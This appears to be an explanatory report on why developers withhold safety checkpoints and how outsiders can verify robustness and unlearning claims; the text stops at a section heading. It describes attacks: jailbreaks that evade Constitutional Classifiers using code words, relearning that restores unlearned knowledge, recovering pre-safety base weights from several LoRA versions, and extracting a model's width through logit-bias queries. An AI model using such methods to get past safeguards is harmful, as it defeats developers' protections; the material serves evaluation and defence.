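# Releasing the model behind an AI safety result: the barriers of proprietary base models, private data and frontier scale

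## What a safety checkpoint is and what outsiders need it for

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that store what it has learned, and its architecture, which is the plan for combining them. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. When a developer announces that a model withstands attack, or no longer has some piece of knowledge, the announcement is based on a measurement of one particular checkpoint, the safety checkpoint. Developers often publish the measurement without releasing the checkpoint.

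In pretraining, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit the model for a task such as answering questions. Safety training is usually fine-tuning on examples that teach the model to refuse certain requests or to stop producing certain material. The base model for a safety method is the model the method starts from, whether it is fresh from pretraining or already tuned for conversation. A production model is one the developer has deployed to customers, often with filters and a standing instruction that customers never see. Some developers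 let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to a closed model.

Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour under deliberate attack. For example, if a pharmacy's chat assistant must not reveal what other customers take, a robust one still refuses when someone claims to be the manager or puts the request in a poem. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge or data. If a man's home address was on a web page in the training text and he asks for its removal, successful unlearning leaves the model no better able to produce the address than if it had never processed the page.

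### What each level of access allows

A reader who has only the paper can judge whether the attacks were hard and whether the test fits the claim. If the paper describes the method fully enough, the reader can also try it on another model. But the reader can't check from the paper whether the developer's own checkpoint behaves as reported.

An API (application programming interface) lets a tester send the model questions and read its answers. Auditors call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations.

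Most outside testing consists only of asking a model questions and reading its answers. This is a good way to find failures. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) include proof of existence among the scientific claims a closed model can support. For example, one prompt that draws out a forbidden answer shows that such a prompt exists. Showing that none exists is much harder. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling answers cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the tester happened to try.

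Closed models have their own problems, which Michaelov and colleagues describe. A provider can change the model between tests. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases. Many tests also need the probability of each possible next word, which a text-only interface does not provide. For robustness claims, the worst problem is that a tester cannot separate the model from the filters and hidden instructions around it. If the interface refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may have come from a filter, so the tester learns little about the weights.

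Some arrangements fall between an ordinary interface and a download. The developer keeps the weights but gives testers more access to the model. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access, such as word probabilities, some internal activity and fine-tuning on the tester's own data. "White-box" access adds a full view of the model's internal states and the freedom to fine-tune towards any objective. Even white-box work can run through an API or on the developer's premises, so a serious test does not strictly require a public release. Testers do need an invitation, however, and researchers without one cannot repeat the work. Testers also need time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

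A tester who has the weights can run the same version for years without a filter, examine its internal activity and train it further. The remaining limit is hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight H100 GPUs (specialised processors) just to run at reduced precision. Those GPUs cost at least $200,000, and full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. Renting machines lowers the upfront cost, but a model of this size is still hard to use even though the download is free.

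### An unlearning claim put to the test

Further training matters most for unlearning, because a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold it. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, describe an attempt at Microsoft to make a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 unlearn the Harry Potter novels. They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels, which made it even readier to steer a sentence towards Hogwarts. They then compared the scores that the two models gave to each possible next token. Where the extra training had raised a score, they lowered it:

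$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and ReLU keeps the increases and sets everything else to zero. They also paired about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic substitutes ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and recorded what the model predicted with the substitutes in place. Fine-tuning the original model towards these generic predictions took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for pretraining.

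After Eldan and Russinovich altered the model, it named Harry Potter's two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon, while its scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. They put the altered checkpoint online, so other people could examine it.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested Eldan and Russinovich's altered model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. On Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, in which GPT-4 rates how much familiarity with the books the model's completions show, the altered model scored 77% below Llama 2. Lynch and colleagues suspected that this measure favoured the method, because the method trains the model to avoid the vocabulary of the series, and avoiding it lowers the score. When they asked trivia questions instead, the gap was much smaller on two-choice questions, and the altered model did slightly better than the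 original on short-answer questions.

Anyone with an interface could have asked those questions. Lynch and colleagues also had the weights, which let them retrain the model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about a tenth of the series. Its familiarity score then came close to that of the original Llama 2 but stayed below that of a copy of Llama 2 given the same extra training. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read answers from the model's internal activity. On easy questions the probes found the right answer as often in the altered model as in the original.

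Evidence from retraining on the novels is limited because the sentences may teach the model their content again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cleaner test. They took facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it answered correctly, the answers must have still been in the weights. Their main test model was Llama 3 8B. When the facts came from pretraining and unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tried.

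Their standard for real removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal is complete only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

that is, if the weights after unlearning carry no information about the answer. Had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, those weights should not look predictably different. A retraining attack that fails is evidence for this condition and falls short of proof, but a tester who can only ask questions has far weaker evidence.

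The test is still needed for newer methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 3.2 model on a small part of the unlearned material substantially restored the rest, and that most models recovered the knowledge even after harmless retraining.

 

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) acknowledges that its method does not resist full fine-tuning, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that relearning weakens both its method and a rival. The test also takes little data or compute. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies it to every checkpoint with 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, and notes that a fixed budget ranks the checkpoints but does not measure their absolute robustness.

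Prompting is sometimes enough to refute an unlearning claim without access to the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering supposedly unlearned knowledge by emphasising the right key words in the question. Even with the weights, a tester may not be able to run a fair test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that the success of retraining varies with the format of the data, and argues that a good test may require knowing which unlearning algorithm the developer used. A tester therefore wants a description of the method as well as the checkpoint.

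### What researchers use weights for

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families. It found 258 (242 without duplicates) that used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, it also reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, of which 137 actually used one.

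Miller and colleagues sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with weights, namely continued pretraining, compressing a model, combining models, benchmarking hardware, and other modifications. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly need weights, though some closed models allow a little of each through an API. Prompting doesn't need weights. Of the papers that required weights, 67% involved fine-tuning, 27% examining internals, 27% compression, 16% other modifications, 8% continued pretraining, 8% combining models, and 1% hardware benchmarking. In the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, researchers only prompted the models. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned a closed model.

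These percentages show which kinds of research cannot be done through an interface. The two most informative tests of the Harry Potter checkpoint, retraining and probing, fall under fine-tuning and examination respectively. The percentages do not measure what share of all AI research depends on weights, because the reviewers had already excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model.

A developer could offer more of both. As of June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning API accepted up to 512 megabytes of data, half of what it had allowed earlier in the CSET study but easily enough for fifty documents. Customers could choose among three training procedures and adjust a few settings. Miller and colleagues describe a study that used this API to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of hostile examples. But customers couldn't look inside the model or use their own training techniques,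 and they could fine-tune only the models OpenAI chose to list, which might not include a safety checkpoint from a research paper.

### The forms a release can take

Solaiman and colleagues treat release as a gradient, in which a developer decides separately about data, code, weights, documentation and licence. For a safety result, the steps are roughly as follows, from least to most open.

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can check |
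|---|---|
| The paper | The reasoning, and whether the method works on a model of their own |
| Code and data | Whether the same procedure gives similar results on another model |
| A separate safety component, such as a filter or an adapter (a small set of added weights) | The component itself, and its effect if they have a suitable base model |
| A research model, prepared separately so that its weights can go out | Everything about that model, and the production model only by inference |
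| The safety checkpoint | The reported result itself |

A developer can nominally take one of these steps and still leave outsiders unable to use what it released. For instance, Solaiman and colleagues observe that code that depends on a company's internal software libraries will largely not run anywhere else.

The difficulty comes from the gap between the top and bottom of the table. A safety method may need only a few pages of description and an hour of computing, and its inventors may be glad to publish it, but the model it is applied to contains years of a company's work. If the team can publish only the method, it has to work out what else it can release, and readers have to judge how much to believe. Developers also withhold some checkpoints because the weights may retain dangerous knowledge and, as Casper and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights once they are public.

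Four other barriers apply even when the knowledge in the model is harmless. Weights can reveal the architecture and training choices of a proprietary base model. They can also contain passages of private training data that outsiders may be able to recover. Rights in the data, the licence of the base model and the terms attached to text generated by other models can each restrict distribution. A research model that avoids these problems costs money to prepare, and the cost rises as the model approaches the scale of the most capable systems.

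## Find out whether the safety change can be separated from the base model

A team that cannot release the whole model behind a safety result may still be able to release the part that makes it safe. To find out, the team needs to list everything that was running when it measured the result. For a production model, this usually includes an input filter, a system prompt, the weights, and an output filter. The team can then switch off the filters and the system prompt one at a time and repeat the measurement. If the result barely changes, the safety comes from the weights. If it gets much worse without the filters, the team should check whether it can publish them.

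### Filters outside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that relies mainly on filters to stop harmful content. The filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway. To train them, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, which the researchers used to fine-tune the classifiers. In automated tests with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the system refused over 95% of attempts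 with the classifiers and 14% without them.

The two classifiers need only text from the guarded model, so an outsider who had them could place them around an open-weight model and attack the combination. The outsider would probably learn a good deal about the original system this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat the classifier's robustness as the main influence on the whole system's robustness, and they even compare classifiers that guarded different Claude models.

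But the classifiers have base models too. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned an early version from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a later one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, both closed models, so publishing the classifiers would still expose a proprietary model, though not the guarded one. They invited 405 people to attack the Sonnet version, and in more than 3,000 estimated hours nobody found a jailbreak that worked across all ten forbidden questions. The 95% figure comes from the Haiku version, so outsiders would need both versions to check both results.

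The constitution and the examples written from it do not contain Claude's weights. An outsider could use them to train a similar classifier on an open base model, and Sharma and colleagues note that the same labelled examples can be used to train other kinds of safeguard. However, they left some details of their method out of the paper to protect the system, so an outsider's copy might differ from the original in important ways.

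OpenAI avoided the problem of a closed base by starting from an open one. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two safeguard models that anyone may download, use and modify. OpenAI fine-tuned them from its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose architecture was already public. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, according to the *gpt-oss model card*. A user gives a safeguard model a piece of content and a written policy, such as a gaming forum's policy on posts that discuss cheating, and the model returns a judgement with its reasoning. Outsiders can attack the safeguard models, retrain them and compare them with the gpt-oss models they started from.

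They still cannot test the safeguard that OpenAI runs in production. OpenAI describes the released models as an open-weight implementation of an approach it developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two on a test that requires a correct judgement under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger released safeguard 46.3%, and the gpt-oss model it is based on 32.5%. On an older public moderation test, the released safeguard and Safety Reasoner scored almost the same. The approach therefore works on an open base model, but the released version scores about six points lower than Safety Reasoner on the harder test.

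Safeguards can also become harder to separate from the base model as developers make them cheaper to run. The classifiers from Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could beat them by having the model use code words, such as food flavourings for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not processed the question. The researchers then tried a classifier that scores the question and answer together. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it at about half the rate of the older design (two in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000), but it cost about 50% more to run.

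To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe that uses the guarded model's own internal activity:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers inside the guarded model at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe has learned, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability of harm. The model computes $\psi_t$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with an external classifier. This system needed over 40 times less computing than the classifier that scored question and answer together, and it flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. However, the probe works only with the model it was trained on. If a developer published $w$ and $b$ but not the model, outsiders could not use the probe because they would have no $\psi_t$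 to put into the formula.

### Changes inside the weights

When the safety comes from further training, the team can write the safe weights as a sum:

$$W_{\text{safe}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$$

$W_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's weights, and $\Delta W$ is the change safety training made to them. If training changed one weight from 0.5137 to 0.5121, its entry in $\Delta W$ would be −0.0016, and the published checkpoint would contain 0.5121.

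Publishing the base model with the safety change added gives competitors nearly everything the base can do, in the same architecture. Safety training aims to preserve the model's general abilities, and a successful method largely does so, as with the Harry Potter checkpoint. Competitors don't get the exact original weights, but they hardly need them, and they can fine-tune away any refusals that get in the way.

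The obvious alternative is to publish only $\Delta W$. It can be very small if the team trains an adapter instead of adjusting every weight. The most common method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). A language model's layers consist largely of matrices, which are tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

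$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The input $x$ might be a list of 4,096 numbers. $A$ reduces it to a much shorter list, whose length is the rank, and $B$ expands that list to full length again. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of added weights as the rank times the sum of the input and output lengths. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that comes to

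$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

The full matrix has 16,777,216 weights, so the adapter is 0.78% of its size. Hu and colleagues made a proportionally smaller adapter for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They used a rank of 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, which produced a 35-megabyte file for a 350-gigabyte model. Anyone running the adapted model still needs the 350-gigabyte base model.

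The adapter can't be used as intended without the base model. The base's earlier layers turn text into 4,096 numbers before it reaches a given matrix, and what each number represents depends on how that particular model was trained. The adapter's corrections fit only those numbers. The adapter would run on another model with matrices of the same size, but its corrections would apply to unrelated patterns. If the matrices were a different size, it would not run. A full difference $\Delta W$ has the same problem, and it is as large as the base. From either one, an outsider could learn which layers the training changed most and the dimensions of the base's matrices, but could not send prompts to the safe model or attack it.

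A team that wants to keep its base model private also has to be careful not to publish both the merged safety checkpoint and its adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that someone with the merged weights can subtract $BA$ to recover $W_0$, the exact base weights.

### How differences worked for LLaMA

Publishing only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base has worked when outsiders could get the base elsewhere. In 2023, the research group LMSYS made a chat assistant, Vicuna, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared online. To comply with LLaMA's licence, LMSYS first released only "delta weights", the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that users cannot use the delta directly and must add it to the original LLaMA weights. The European Open Source AI Index records the same arrangement for another derivative,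 StableVicuna-13B.

This was only a minor inconvenience for researchers, who obtained LLaMA from Meta, downloaded the delta and added the two to get the complete model for testing. LMSYS had no right to pass on the weights it withheld, but its readers could get them elsewhere. By contrast, a developer with a closed base owns the missing weights and is their only possible source. If it published only a delta, the base would be completely protected, but readers could not check anything about the safe model's behaviour.

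### Recovering the base from several versions

Releasing several adapted versions of one base model, rather than just one, risks exposing the base model's weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that an attacker can work out these weights by comparing the versions, even when every adapter is already merged and the attacker has never had the base.

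Each released matrix $W'_i$ is the sum of the shared original $W$ and that version's own change $M_i$. From one matrix alone, nobody can tell where the original ends and the change begins, just as nobody can tell whether 12 came from 10 plus 2 or from 9 plus 3. With several matrices there is more to go on, because $W$ must be the same in all of them and LoRA limits every $M_i$ to a low rank. Horwitz and colleagues start by averaging the released matrices as a rough guess at $W$. They then repeat two steps:

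$$M_i = \text{top}_r(W'_i - W), \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(W'_i - M_i)$$

The attacker first estimates each change by subtracting the current guess at $W$ from each released matrix and keeping only the $r$ strongest patterns in the remainder, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. They then subtract those estimates from the released matrices and average the results to get a better guess at $W$. The attacker doesn't need to know the rank in advance, since they can work it out from the differences between pairs of versions. The attack uses no training data and never runs the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, it took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

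Horwitz and colleagues needed five tuned versions to recover the image generator Stable Diffusion, and they used ones other people had posted on a public website. For Mistral-7B, they used eight versions trained on pairs of better and worse answers, or twelve trained on example conversations. With the eight versions, the remaining error in a typical weight was about a million times smaller than the distance between a tuned version and the base. The recovered model also produced text very close to the original's.

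The attack works only if all the versions come from the same base and their developers used LoRA, and many releases do not meet these conditions. Horwitz and colleagues left recovery after full fine-tuning as an open problem, and it is probably the hardest case. They did not know of any developer that had released several versions of one foundation model with LoRA safety training, but they also knew of no defence against the attack.

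A team that releases a single safety checkpoint is therefore not exposed to this attack, but a team that compares eight safety methods on one closed base and releases all eight merged checkpoints may well be. The first of those checkpoints would already have given away most of the base's commercial value. The attack also recovers the exact model from before safety training, including any behaviour that the training had suppressed, so it matters more to a team worried about misuse than to one worried about competitors.

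### Knowledge in removable modules

The weight changes described so far all happened after pretraining, but a developer can also plan for separation from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that confines dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete. Most of the team members work at the research company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

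GRAM starts with an untrained transformer, the usual kind of model. Every layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and GRAM adds a small group of neurons to each block for every sensitive domain. The neurons added for one domain form a module. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with four modules in their most realistic experiment, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each module had 49.2 million parameters, and its part of each block was a tenth as wide as the general part.

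The developer sorts the training text by domain, and the label on each batch determines which weights the model uses. On a batch of general text, the model predicts with the general weights, and training updates them. Occasionally one randomly chosen module is also active, so that the general weights work equally well with or without it. On a batch about virology, the model uses both the general weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during this step. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Roland and colleagues set the chance of updating them at one half. A lower chance isolates the knowledge better but leaves the model somewhat less competent in the domain.

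After training, the output of each block is a sum over its modules:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the general part, which is always on, and the others are the sensitive modules. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches a module off, and the developer can delete its weights before a release. Four sensitive modules allow 16 combinations from one training run.

A model keeps some ability in a deleted domain because general knowledge carries over. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues deleted the module for stories about deadlines. The model then predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through its training. A model trained without those stories reached 65%. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, they tried to restore the deleted knowledge by retraining on about half a million tokens from the deleted domain.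 The GRAM model recovered about as little as models trained on filtered data, whereas a model that had unlearned the domain after pretraining recovered most of it. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size they tried, up to 5 billion parameters.

Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before an open-weight release. This would help a team that is withholding a checkpoint because of the virology knowledge it contains, but not a team whose base model is proprietary. Deleting all four modules removes fewer than 200 million parameters and leaves in place all the general weights, which the company wants to keep private. The team can't publish the modules instead, because a virology module depends on the general weights around it, as an adapter does, and contains the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

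GRAM also cannot be applied to an existing checkpoint, because the separation has to happen during pretraining. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in any production model.

### What each method leaves to release

Three other methods produce no separate safety component that works without the base. In full adversarial training, the developer generates attacks and trains the model to withstand them, which may change any of the weights. Unlearning by fine-tuning also spreads its changes through the existing weights. Filtering removes unwanted text before pretraining, so the safe checkpoint is itself the base and there is no earlier, unsafe version to subtract from it.

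| Method | What the developer can release without the closed base | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | The classifiers, if their own base is open; otherwise the rules and training examples | Which attacks the classifiers stop when they guard an open model, or whether the recipe produces a good classifier |
| Probes on internal activity | The probe's weights, training examples and code | Whether the same training produces a useful probe for an open model |
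| Adapter | The adapter and its training code | Where the training changed the model, and whether the method works on an open base |
| Full adversarial training | The attacks, the code and the weight difference | Whether the attacks were hard, and whether the training protects another model |
| Unlearning by fine-tuning | The code, the weight difference and a description of the material to forget | Whether another model still lacks the knowledge after retraining |
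| Filtering of pretraining data | The filter and its rules | What the filter misses in public text |
| Removable modules | The code and the labelling rules | Whether deletion works in a new model trained from scratch |

A released filter is informative because the method depends on finding the unwanted text. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing the labels from half of their training data and treating the unlabelled text as harmless. The filtered models then did as well in the domains meant to be removed as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%, probably because its modules absorbed much of the unlabelled text. An outsider with the filter can run it on public virology documents and count how many get through, without the developer's weights.

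## Work out what the weights would reveal about architecture and training

When a team cannot separate the safety change from the base model, outsiders can check the result only if the team releases the whole checkpoint. The usual objection is that competitors would learn how the company builds its models. They would certainly learn the architecture, because nobody can run a model without it. They would learn much less about the training data, and very little about the training recipe, meaning the order, settings and rewards the company used.

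### What anyone can read from a released model

A weight file is a collection of named tables of numbers, and the size of each table shows part of the model's design. For example, one table in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row holds the numbers that represent that token inside the model. The table has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, so the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it carries for each token, is 2,880. Counting the repeated groups of tables gives the number of layers, which is 36.

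Table sizes leave some choices open. In each layer, an attention step lets the model draw on earlier tokens, using several "heads" in parallel. A table that produces 4,096 numbers could serve 64 heads of 64 numbers each or 32 heads of 128. Developers record such choices in a short settings file and in the code that runs the model, and they have to publish both if anyone is to use the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these details for the larger model:

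| Design choice | gpt-oss-120b | Where an outsider finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | Table names |
| Width | 2,880 | Table sizes |
| Vocabulary | 201,088 tokens | Table sizes and the tokenizer |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | Table sizes |
| Experts used for each token | 4 | Settings |
| Attention heads | 64, sharing 8 sets of stored values | Settings |
| Attention pattern | Layers alternate between all earlier text and a window of 128 tokens | Settings and code |

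The experts are alternative versions of the MLP block, and a small component called a router picks four of them for each token, so gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters per token. The number of parameters used per token may be the most commercially sensitive figure in the table, because competitors who knew it for a production model could estimate what each answer costs to produce, and customers could compare that cost with the price.

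Outsiders can also see which published ideas a developer adopted. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* goes component by component through the changes since OpenAI's GPT-2, including a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text. It also discusses dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training. Developers have largely abandoned it, probably because large language models usually process their data only once. A weight file would not show whether a particular company had used dropout, because it adds no weights and is inactive once training ends. Much of a training recipe is missing from the weight file for the same reason.

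OpenAI did not release most of the details of how it trained the models. Its model card describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, but does not list the sources or their proportions. OpenAI used filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biological weapons. It then trained the models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, using techniques similar to those behind its closed model o3. The card gives the computing time for pretraining but not the learning rates or the reward rules. A competitor could copy the architecture exactly from this release without learning how to train an equally good model.

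### When OpenAI kept a single width secret

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found a way to work out the width of one of OpenAI's models through the public API. Seventeen months before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI asked them not to publish that width. At the time, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or architecture, citing competition and safety.

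The method relies on the last step of a language model. By then, the model has turned the prompt into a hidden vector $h$, a list of numbers as long as the model is wide. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

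An outsider sends three prompts. Inside the model, their hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5), but the outsider receives only the scores:

$$(1, 2, 3, 0), \quad (3, 1, 4, 5), \quad (5, 5, 10, 5)$$

The third list is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, because each hidden vector has only two numbers. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore two, and so is the width. The outsider has learned the width without access to $W$ or to any hidden vector.

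In a real model, rounding errors prevent exact mixtures, so Carlini and colleagues measured the strength of each independent pattern in the scores and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 patterns. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the method gave 757, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

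No production API returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it also let users add a bias to a token's score to make it more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias $B$ to push tokens into the top five, four at a time, beside a reference token $R$. A log-probability $y$ is the token's score minus a term that is the same for every token, so the term disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

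$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every score relative to the reference token, which is enough for the attack.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested this method on five models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two small models from the GPT-3 family. For under $20 in total, they also recovered both models' full final matrices, except for an unknown mixing of the columns that cannot be determined from the scores. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo too, and OpenAI confirmed it. They did not extract that model's final matrix, but estimated that doing so would cost under $2,000 for one version and about $8,000 for another.

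They published the widths of the older models, which OpenAI had retired, but withheld the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) soon published an independent estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, from queries that cost less than $1,000.

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues released their paper. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they warned the vulnerable providers in December 2023. Google acted first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited users' ability to combine the bias setting with the returned probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues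 also suggested disguising a model's width by adding meaningless dimensions to the final layer, and they made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way.

The attack recovers one layer and cannot easily go further, because the earlier layers are not simple multiplications. An API therefore hides most of a model's architecture, while a weight release would reveal all of it. OpenAI's caution over a single number shows that developers took such secrecy seriously. But by August 2025 it was willing to publish the corresponding number for gpt-oss, a model it had prepared for release.

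### What the vocabulary reveals about the data

Some facts about training data are public before a developer releases any weights. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models, the programs that split text into tokens, so that customers can estimate their bills. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The order of these joins shows what was common in the sample.

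Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this record to estimate the proportions of different languages and kinds of text. Suppose a sample contains only English and computer code, and $\alpha$ is the English share. One pair of characters occurs 6 times per thousand in English and once per thousand in code, and another occurs twice in English and 5 times in code. If the tokenizer joined the first pair before the second, the first must have been at least as common in the whole sample:

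$$6\alpha + 1(1-\alpha) \ge 2\alpha + 5(1-\alpha)$$

This gives $\alpha \ge 0.5$, so at least half of the sample was English. Thousands of joins each produce such a limit, and together the limits narrow the estimate to a small range. In tests on tokenizers with known data, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times more accurate than those of simpler methods. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text was not in English.

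The estimate describes the tokenizer's training data, which a developer may have collected separately from the model's. The same doubt applies to an estimate in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They examined the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain more than two Chinese characters and classed 46.6% of them as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography. Frequent tokens tend to enter a vocabulary early, so the researchers used a token's position to estimate how common it had been. They concluded that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They tested the method on public datasets but acknowledged that they could not check the figure for GPT-4o.

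GPT-4o also had trouble with its own polluted tokens, explaining 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining and absent from later training. The gap would also make sense if OpenAI built the vocabulary from uncleaned text and then removed most of the spam before training the model.

### What the gpt-oss weights added

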